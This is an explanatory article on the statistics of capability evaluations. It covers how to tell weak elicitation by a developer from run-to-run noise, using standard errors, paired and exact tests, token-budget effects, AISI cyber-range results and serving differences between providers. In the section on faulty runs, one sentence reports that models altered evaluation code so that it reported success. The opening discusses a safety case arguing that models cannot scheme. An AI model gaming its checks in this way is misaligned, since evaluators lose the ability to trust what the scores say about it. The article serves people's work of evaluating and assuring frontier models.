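# Telling under-elicitation apart from run-to-run variance in capability evaluation results

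## What a gap between two scores can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a pathogen. The company that built the model normally runs these tests before release. An outside reviewer, such as a government institute, may then run them again to check the company's claims. The two sometimes get different scores. For example, a developer might report a 30% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, while a reviewer running what both regard as the same test reports 40%.

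The ten points matter because developers rest safety claims on low scores. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) will rely on inability, meaning that the model is safe because it stays below certain capability thresholds. If the relevant threshold is 35%, the two scores fall on opposite sides of it. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an inability argument also needs the premise that the tester's methods reliably draw out the ability in question. A reviewer who draws more ability out of the same model casts doubt on that premise, and so on every other low score the developer obtained with the same methods. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme (covertly pursue their own aims) made the related point in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming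 Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the tests measure behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim is that the models lack an ability.

But the ten-point gap may mean nothing, and explaining why requires a few definitions. A task is one problem in the test. A run is one attempt by the model at one task, from a fresh start. In the simplest scoring, a run counts 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the score is the average over all tasks. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and the loop in which it acts. Many people call this a harness, but *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves that word for the machinery that hosts and grades the runs. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, that the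 model may read and write in one run before the scaffold stops it.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, lists the usual techniques: improving prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several attempts, guiding the model through the work with a scaffold, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, also counts. Under-elicitation is a test result below what the model could reach with the effort that the safety claim assumes. That effort depends on the attacker, since attackers differ in skill, expertise and computing power. A claim about what a lone amateur could do assumes much less effort than a claim about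 a well-funded intelligence service, so a score of 30% might be a fair result for the first claim and badly under-elicited for the second.

### Five explanations

Chance is the first explanation to consider for a gap between two scores, because it is always present. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating each combination ten times with nothing changed. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs, the same model wrote the same first 93 tokens on the same task, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. This led to different first search commands, and one run then put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other found the right place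 and passed. Both runs used temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of each token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

The two parties may also have measured different quantities. One may report the chance that a single run succeeds (pass@1), the other the chance that at least one of several runs does (pass@k), and the second number is never lower. They may even use the same name for different quantities. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* uses "pass rate" to mean the fraction of attempts that succeed, while *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an update on the same institute's work, uses it to mean the share of tasks the model solved at least once. The two parties can also use different subsets of the tasks, or different rules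 for which runs to count.

Faulty runs or tasks can raise or lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from published logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did. Tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some benchmarks. A scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other cases, models scored too high because they found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts or altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

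A reviewer of a safety claim worries most that the gap comes from weaker elicitation by one side. Weaker elicitation can easily lower a score by ten points. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2, another model they tested, averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. A tester who had tried only the worse scaffold could not have told from the score alone that the model could do nearly twice as well. AISI cites research in which elicitation raised performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

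Finally, the two parties may have tested different versions of the model. The developer may have used a checkpoint from weeks before release. A company can also change a model without changing its name, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, lists such drift as a source of inconsistent results.

These explanations can act together, and it is not always clear which one applies. Refusals are especially hard to classify. AISI examined 6,390 runs on 71 hacking tasks and found that one model refused the task in 10% of its attempts, while another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Such a run scores zero even if the model could have solved the task. If the safety claim covers attackers who know how to talk a model out of refusing, the tester has under-elicited. If a filter outside the model cut the run short, it seems more natural to call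 this a fault in the run. Token budgets raise the same difficulty. A tight budget spoils a test of general hacking ability, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, but it is part of the definition when the test is of one particular model, scaffold and budget.

### The standard error and the two kinds of variance in it

How large a gap can chance produce? The usual starting point is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the value that endless repetition would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar tasks. For a score s on N tasks with one run each, the standard error is then

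SE = √( s(1 − s) / N )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. A method that builds intervals in this way will cover the true value in about 95% of repetitions. With 100 tasks, the developer's 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from 21% to 39%. The reviewer's 40% has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from 30% to 50%.

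It is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself than to check whether the two scores' intervals overlap. When the scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 6.7 points. The interval for the gap is therefore 10 ± 13 points, which includes zero, so on this calculation chance alone could explain the difference.

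The calculation needs a reasonably large number of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard formula usually gives error bars that are much too small on specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that with 100 questions the errors matter only for very improbable results. Nobody defends the formula for ten tasks, where an exact interval computed from the binomial distribution is safer.

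There is a deeper problem with using this standard error to judge a repeated test. It mixes two kinds of variance. Write p for the chance that the model solves a particular task in a single run; p differs from task to task. The law of total variance then splits the s(1 − s) in the formula into two parts:

total variance = variance of p across tasks + mean of p(1 − p)

The variance of p across tasks is task-sampling variance, which Wang calls data noise. It arises because some tasks are easier than others, so a different draw of tasks would have given a different average. The mean of p(1 − p) is run-to-run variance, which Wang calls prediction noise. It arises because the model's results vary between runs on the same task.

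Two tests can have the same standard error but very different run-to-run variance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks in one test, while in another it always solves 50 tasks and never solves the other 50. It scores about 50% on both, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 5 points for each. A repeat of the first test could easily return 44% or 57%, but a repeat of the second will always return exactly 50%. If a reviewer repeats a developer's test and wants to know whether the scores differ by more than chance, the 5-point standard error is right for the first test and far too large for the second.

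Running each task K times and averaging the results reduces run-to-run variance to the mean of p(1 − p) divided by K, but leaves task-sampling variance unchanged. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so task-sampling variance is 1/12 and run-to-run variance is 1/6 with one run per task. A second run per task cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model under test and can push p on individual tasks towards 0 or 1. That turns run-to-run variance into task-sampling variance, which repeating the runs can't reduce.

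### Comparing task by task

When both parties used the same tasks, comparing only the two averages throws information away. A paired comparison looks at each task in turn and asks how the two results differ on it. Here is a miniature version of the opening example, with ten tasks, one run per task on each side, and 1 for a success:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
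| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 points |

The two sides disagree on three tasks out of ten. The variance of the differences is the share of tasks with a disagreement minus the square of the gap, so 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. Dividing by ten and taking the square root gives a standard error of 17 points for the gap, against 21 points for a comparison that doesn't match results by task. Matching lowers the standard error because some tasks are easy for both sides or hard for both, and subtracting the results task by task cancels that shared difficulty.

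The sign test is even simpler. It discards the seven tasks on which the sides agree. Of the other three, two favour the reviewer and one the developer. If only chance separated the two sides, each of these would be a fair coin toss. Three tosses always split at least two to one, so the result is no evidence of a real difference. Five to nil would not be enough either at the customary 5% level, since five tosses all fall the same way 6.3% of the time. Six to nil would be enough (3.1%). A ten-task test with one run per side therefore cannot show a real difference at that level unless the gap is at least 60 percentage points.

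Pairing helps more visibly on larger tests. For two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 tasks, Wang reports that an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 12 points to reach the 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. But when Kotawala (2026) applied paired tests to two public leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, 11 of 40 comparisons on one, and 4 of 9 comparisons between neighbours in the top ten of the other, still did not reach a conventional standard of resolution.

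### The same model on the same tasks

Miller and Wang mostly compare two different models. A developer and a reviewer who test the same model are in a simpler position. If they use the same tasks and equivalent settings, each task has a single value of p that applies to both parties. Settings are equivalent if the scaffold, temperature, token budget and grading are the same, or differ only in ways that do not affect performance.

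Take one task and let each side run it K times. The developer's average on that task has expected value p and variance p(1 − p)/K. So does the reviewer's. Subtract one from the other: the expected difference is p − p, which is zero however hard or easy the task is, and because the runs are independent the variances add up to 2p(1 − p)/K. The gap between the two scores is the average of these differences over N tasks. Its variance is the sum of the N separate variances divided by N², and the standard error follows:

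SE of the gap = √( 2 × mean of p(1 − p) / (N × K) )

The formula does not include the variance of p across tasks. Miller and Wang both reach this result. Miller's expression for two models has a term for task-sampling variance, ω² = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where A and B are the models' chances of success on each task. This term is zero when the two models are the same. Wang derives the same-model case directly and gets twice the mean run-to-run variance. If the developer and the reviewer made different numbers of runs, the sum of each side's 1/K replaces 2/K.

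Testers don't know each task's p, so they have to estimate it. With several runs per task, they can use the observed success rate as p, but the resulting p(1 − p) is too small on average and must be multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task. This correction fails with a single run, because every observed rate is then 0 or 1 and the product is always zero. Two parties with one run each can still get an estimate by combining their results. If both face the same p, they disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share of tasks on which they disagree estimates the numerator of the formula. In the ten-task example that share is 0.3, which gives a standard error of √(0.3/10), or 17 points, as before. The same assumption justifies the fair coin in the sign test. For one model under equivalent settings, "developer succeeds, reviewer fails" and "reviewer succeeds,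 developer fails" both have probability p(1 − p), so a disagreement is equally likely to go either way.

Reviewers often have only the developer's average score, without results for individual tasks. Wang compared many models and benchmarks and found that the noise in a paired comparison can be predicted from the score alone. The variance of the difference between two models' results is close to s(1 − s), the figure for a single model's score. Wang explains this with a simple model of how difficulty varies, in which the values of p follow a Beta distribution with most tasks near 0 or near 1. For that distribution, 2 × mean of p(1 − p) equals s(1 − s) exactly. Wang also found that run-to-run variance usually exceeds task-sampling variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from run-to-run variance was about twice the one from task sampling.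 On SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from a common starting point. More runs therefore improve precision considerably, even in comparisons between different models.

The prediction has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, task-sampling variance dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run variance dominated at 0.8, though the total was about the same at both. The prediction also fails for models that do little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of scoring.

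Measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues provide an independent check on the rule. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one scaffold. If the mean of p(1 − p) is half of 0.344 × 0.656, scores from repeated passes through 500 tasks should have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which matches the measured value. In the other scaffold the model averaged 31.4%, and the rule again gives 1.5 points, but the measured value was 1.0. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the disagreement is not alarming. If anything, the rule seems to overestimate the noise, which is the safer error for a reviewer considering a claim of weak testing.

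For scores of 30% and 40%, with ten tasks and one run on each side, the rule implies that a gap due to chance alone would stay within about 30 points in 95% of repetitions. With 100 tasks, the limit is a little over 9 points, so a ten-point gap falls just outside it. With 500 tasks, or with 100 tasks and five runs each, it is about 4 points. Those two cases give the same limit because the formula depends only on the product N × K. The earlier unpaired calculation for 100 tasks gave ±13 points, so the same ten-point gap did not appear unusual. That range was wider because it included task-sampling variance that the two parties share.

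If a gap is too large for this formula, at least one of the formula's assumptions is false. One side may have elicited less, tested a different version of the model, used a broken tool, or defined success differently. The size of the gap does not show which of these happened. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so a server failure that spoils fifty runs in one afternoon will produce a larger spread than the formula allows for.

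### When the choice of tasks matters again

Leaving out task-sampling variance is right only when the claim is about these particular tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly on one measure but not the other.

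Safety claims nearly always extend beyond these 100 hacking tasks to networks that nobody has put into a test. So when the developer or the reviewer moves from "the scores differ" to "the model can break into about 40% of systems like these", the error bar has to include task-sampling variance again, and the relevant interval for the reviewer's score is again 30% to 50%. The same applies if the two parties drew different tasks from a common pool. It also applies if the reviewer has found a real difference between two scaffolds and wants to know how large it would be on new tasks, since the better scaffold's advantage will vary from task to task.

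This wider error bar grows further when tasks come in related groups. A tester learns less about general hacking ability from ten challenges built around one piece of vulnerable software than from ten unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for such clusters on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside reviewers judged the developer's stealth tests less independent of one another than their raw number suggested. Clusters don't widen the error bar for the same-model, same-task comparison, because runs on related tasks are still separate draws, even though the tasks may have similar values of p.

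### Which way the gap points

The sign of the gap gives information that its size does not. Chance is equally likely to push the gap either way. Faults can also push it either way, because a bug can block correct solutions and a shortcut can let false ones through. Under-elicitation, however, only lowers a score. If the reviewer gets 40% and the developer gets 30%, weak elicitation can explain the gap only if the developer under-elicited the model. If the reviewer had got 20%, it would be natural to suspect the reviewer's own set-up, and the developer's 30% would remain the better evidence of what the model can do.

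A reviewer looking for under-elicitation by the developer might prefer a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the suspected direction. In the sign test, five tasks with gaps in that direction and none in the other would then be enough, since the probability of this happening by chance is 3.1%. But the reviewer has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, because choosing it once the direction of the gap is known doubles the actual rate of false alarms.

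The higher of two noisy average scores is a biased estimate of a model's true level, because the higher of two equally good measurements is usually the one that benefited more from chance. Taking the higher result is sound for a single hard task that the model clearly solved by legitimate means, because a model cannot display an ability it lacks.

A gap of zero does not rule out under-elicitation by either party. If the developer and the reviewer both used the same mediocre scaffold and tight token budget, their scores will be close, and more runs will bring them closer, but both scores may be well below what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

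## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

The most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities are long and expensive, so reviewers often have far fewer runs than the 100 or 500 in the earlier examples. One such test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens.

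These results are for different models or checkpoints, and AISI tested all of them, so the gaps between them are not disagreements between a developer and a reviewer. They are useful here because a reviewer often has to work with counts this small. Suppose a developer reported 3 of 10 and a reviewer got 6 of 10 for the same model. Would that gap reflect more than run-to-run variance?

### Comparing 3 of 10 with 6 of 10

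With a single task, the only chance variation between the two counts is run-to-run variance. The binomial distribution describes it exactly, giving the probability of each number of successes in ten independent attempts. For 3 of 10, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7%, the true success rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 6 of 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. Any true rate between 26% and 65% is therefore compatible with both results.

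Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. There were 20 runs and 9 successes in all. If it made no difference who ran the test, the 9 successes would fall at random among the 20 runs, and each of the 167,960 ways of choosing 9 runs out of 20 would be equally likely. This table counts the ways that produce each split:

| Developer's successes | Reviewer's successes | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
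| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 450 |
| 2 | 7 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 6 | 25,200 |
| 4 | 5 | 52,920 |

The remaining splits are the same with the two sides swapped. The first four rows contain every split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 in the reviewer's favour, a total of 31,060 ways. Including the equally uneven splits in the developer's favour doubles this to 62,120, and dividing by 167,960 gives a p-value of 0.37. If only chance separated the two sides, they would still differ by at least this much 37% of the time. With the developer at 3 of 10, the reviewer would have needed 9 successes to get a p-value below the customary 0.05, since 8 gives 0.07.

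That doesn't mean the two true rates are the same. Suppose they really were 30% and 60%. With ten attempts on each side, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A standard approximation for the number of attempts needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

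where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the 80% power. For 30% and 60% this is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation and needs nearly 50. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt on The Last Ones, so 50 attempts would cost at most about $4,000 per side. That seems cheap for a decision about releasing a frontier model. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, however, would take about 350 attempts per side.

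About ten attempts are enough when the difference is extreme. In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. Even three failed attempts by the older model would give a p-value of 0.002 against 12 successes in 12 runs. But a set-up error had placed the two Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended, which made the task easier than planned, and no calculation on the success counts could have revealed this.

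### What no successes in ten attempts allows

Developers who claim that a model can't do something often report a score of zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore show only that the true rate is below 26%, with one-sided 95% confidence. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts still has about a 6% chance of failing all ten. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 straight failures, and lowering it to 5% takes 59.

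AISI made ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and none finished. The early Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this difference, so completions alone do not establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. AISI made only five full-length attempts with each of several other models, and five failures are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 45%.

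Zero successes and three successes are still very different results for a safety case. One legitimate success shows that the model can finish the range, while repeated failures only lower the upper bound on its success rate. If the safety claim covers an attacker who can try repeatedly, a 10% success rate may matter nearly as much as a 60% one.

### Why the usual error bars fail here

The usual standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 58% for 3 of 10, compared with 7% to 65% for the exact method. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a symmetric bell curve. Ten attempts are too few for the theorem to apply, especially when the true rate is near 0 or 1 and the distribution of scores is lopsided.

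Bowyer and colleagues calculate that the lower end of the interval falls below zero, which is impossible for a success rate, whenever the score is above zero but less than 1/(1 + N/1.96²). For ten attempts this limit is 28%, so it happens with one or two successes. With no successes the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. This is the worst error for a reviewer of an inability claim. If the true rate is 10%, all ten attempts will fail 35% of the time, which is the main reason the formula's "95%" interval contains the true rate in only 65% of repetitions.

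The problem shrinks slowly as the number of observations grows. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results of 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations each, with known true rates. Even at 100 observations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also did poorly. Resampling ten failures always produces ten failures, so the bootstrap interval for a score of zero has no width either.

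The exact interval, by contrast, is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, a better approximation that standard software includes, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each true rate was before the test. Theirs is uniform, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After S successes in N attempts, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 11% to 61% for 3 of 10, and from 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

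The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one true rate is higher than the other. For 6 of 10 against 3 of 10, it is about 90%. This probability can be so high despite a p-value of 0.37 because the calculation assumes that the two rates are unrelated, which gives no probability to their being equal. The assumption is reasonable for two checkpoints, which probably differ at least slightly. But for the same model under the same settings, equality is the main hypothesis to test, and the 90% figure overstates the case for a real gap. If the reviewer instead starts with even odds between one shared rate and two unrelated rates, the ten attempts on each side raise the probability of two different rates only from 50% to 54%.

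### Counting steps as well as completions

Counting only completions treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2. AISI also reported the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the early Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. This average separates the two models better than completions do, but by less than the six-step lead suggests. Mythos Preview's ten runs completed 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96, leaving 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Its failed runs therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average, and most of its lead comes from the three runs that finished.

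The same arithmetic gives a minimum standard error of about 2.2 steps for the average of 22, which would apply if all seven unfinished runs had stopped at exactly the same step. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, the standard error of the gap would be at least 3.1 steps, and a lead of six steps would be just under two standard errors. That is stronger evidence of a difference than the completion counts of 3 of 10 and 0 of 10, but it is borderline at best.

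Ten runs of 32 steps count as ten observations, not 320, because the steps form a chain and a run that gets stuck at step 18 usually has no chance to try the later ones. To test the difference, a reviewer needs the number of steps completed in each run. The reviewer can then run a permutation test, shuffling the twenty numbers between the two sides many times and counting how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. The reviewer can use Fisher's test in the same way for successes and failures. AISI published the average and the range from the worst run to the best, but a developer and a reviewer could easily exchange the full list.

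A record of the steps can also change how to interpret a score of zero. The early Mythos Preview never finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so AISI's judgement that this checkpoint was stronger did not depend only on the difference between 3 and 6 completions of The Last Ones.

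### Scores that are still rising at the token limit

AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens used. The line for the early Mythos Preview was still rising when the runs reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further progress beyond that point. A hundred more attempts at the same limit would measure the success rate at 100 million tokens much more precisely, but would not show what the model could do with 200 million.

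A score can be precise but misleading if the token limit is too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped the newer checkpoint's ten runs at 25 million, and the model had worked in the same way up to that point, the score would have been 0 of 10 instead of 6 of 10. If a developer made a thousand attempts at 25 million tokens and every one failed, it could claim with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 0.3%. That would be correct for attackers who stop at 25 million tokens but badly wrong for those who use four times as many.

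An attacker who can spend $80 on an attempt can probably spend $200. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of those runs, all of which succeeded. If the safety claim covers attackers with that much money, a score still rising at a lower limit is direct evidence that the tester stopped too soon.

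A developer and a reviewer may have good reasons to use a low token limit. AISI gives models only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks when it tracks progress over time, because this keeps older and newer models comparable. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, especially on the longest tasks, since the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that one recent model could complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Two parties that used different limits can compare their scores at the smaller one if they recorded when each success occurred, but the result at the larger limit is better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

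AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Extending the pattern of steady gains far beyond the tested range would be risky, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the rates precisely.

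Small samples can distort the shape of a curve as well as its height. For the early Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, AISI's chart of The Last Ones uses the same ten runs up to 100 million tokens. For Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5, it uses 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If those five happened to be better than the rest, the average would jump at 10 million tokens even if the extra tokens had no effect. The band from worst run to best would also tend to narrow there because fewer runs contribute to it.

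McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, propose a rule for deciding whether a curve has levelled off:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The Last Ones has five runs of 32 steps, so one extra step in one run raises the score by 0.6 points. Between 50 million and 100 million tokens, that gives a slope of about 2, so growth counts as weak only if none of the five runs gained a step over that range. "Still rising" might mean only one more step in one run, so a reviewer should look at the size of the slope as well as the label.

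By this rule, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one. The Mythos Preview result weakens AISI's earlier expectation that recent models would gain most from budgets above 100 million tokens. That checkpoint's remaining failures look more like stuck runs than runs cut short, and a fresh attempt may help a stuck model more than extra tokens would.

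Larger budgets also made little difference on some other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on average. A low limit alone therefore does not show that a score is under-elicited. Elicitation could still be inadequate when a larger budget does not raise the score, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold, and a better one might have helped the stuck runs make progress again.

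## One model served by different providers: the GPQA Diamond tests

A developer can test a model on its own servers, while an outside reviewer often uses an API, an interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers. Many companies offer APIs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes independent benchmark results, found that scores depended on the provider for every model it tried, even though all providers claim to run the same model.

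The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and four Chinese open-weight models through different providers and kept everything else constant. To save money, it averaged four runs per provider instead of the usual 8 to 32. The software retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if they still failed. Epoch AI normally clears all errors before it reports a score on its public benchmarking page, but here it counted them because it wanted to measure the providers as well as the models.

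Some providers returned rate-limit errors, which a server sends when a customer makes too many requests in a short time. These errors were most common with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and they lowered the affected scores substantially. Retries would have fixed nearly all of these failures if they had been independent. Even if 30% of requests failed, the chance of four failures in a row would be under 1%. But a retry sent a moment later probably hits the same limit and fails too.

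Other providers returned empty answers or cut answers off before the token limit. Three enforced a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request specified a higher one. A cut-off answer will often score zero even if the reasoning was good, because several common GPQA prompts have the model give its chosen letter on the last line. Testing gpt-oss-120b properly on these questions takes more than 32,000 tokens, and Epoch AI dropped the providers that did not allow enough. A few answers ran past a ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it reached the limit.

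One fault produced no error message. gpt-oss-120b has a reasoning-effort setting with three levels, which controls how much it reasons before answering. OpenRouter did not pass this setting on correctly to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A reviewer who tested only at high effort would have received a normal-looking score from a model running at some other level. The reviewer would have accidentally under-elicited the model and could have discovered this only by comparing levels.

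Providers served GLM-4.6, the newer model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often come with serving bugs that disappear over time. This is a problem for reviewers of dangerous capabilities, who usually test a model around its release. The developer's own API can serve as a reference, but reviewers may not want to send it private test questions. The format of the requests can also matter. MiniMax, another developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and the standard format most testers use.

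### Six points between prompts

Epoch AI also examined whether the test's prompt and temperature affected scores. Four public versions of GPQA Diamond word the prompt differently and have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It judged these differences not statistically significant because the test has only 198 questions, and scores varied by the same amount when it repeated one version unchanged.

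The usual formula makes this plausible. At 77%, the middle of the range, the standard error is

SE = √( 0.77 × 0.23 / 198 ) = 0.030

or 3.0 points. For two independent scores, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points, so the 95% interval for a six-point gap is 6 ± 8.3 points, which includes zero.

This calculation overstates the variation expected by chance, because every setting used the same 198 questions. If prompts and temperatures made no difference, the task-sampling variance would cancel, and the standard error of the gap between two single runs would be 3.0 points by Wang's approximation. A six-point gap would then be just past the 5% limit of 5.9 points. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of a group of scores, which usually lie further apart than two scores picked in advance. With four settings and one run each, the range would be no more than about 7.7 points in 95% of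 repetitions by chance alone, so a range of six points would be unremarkable.

Epoch AI does not say how many runs each average came from. If each came from four, the limit would fall to 3.8 points, and it would be likely that the prompts or temperatures had some effect on these questions. Epoch AI's remark about unchanged repeats fits the calculation for single runs, since eight single runs at 77% would span about 6 points on average. A reviewer who got 80% from one run after a developer had reported 74% from another would have very little evidence of weak elicitation.

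### What temperature does

For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit. The serving software then converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

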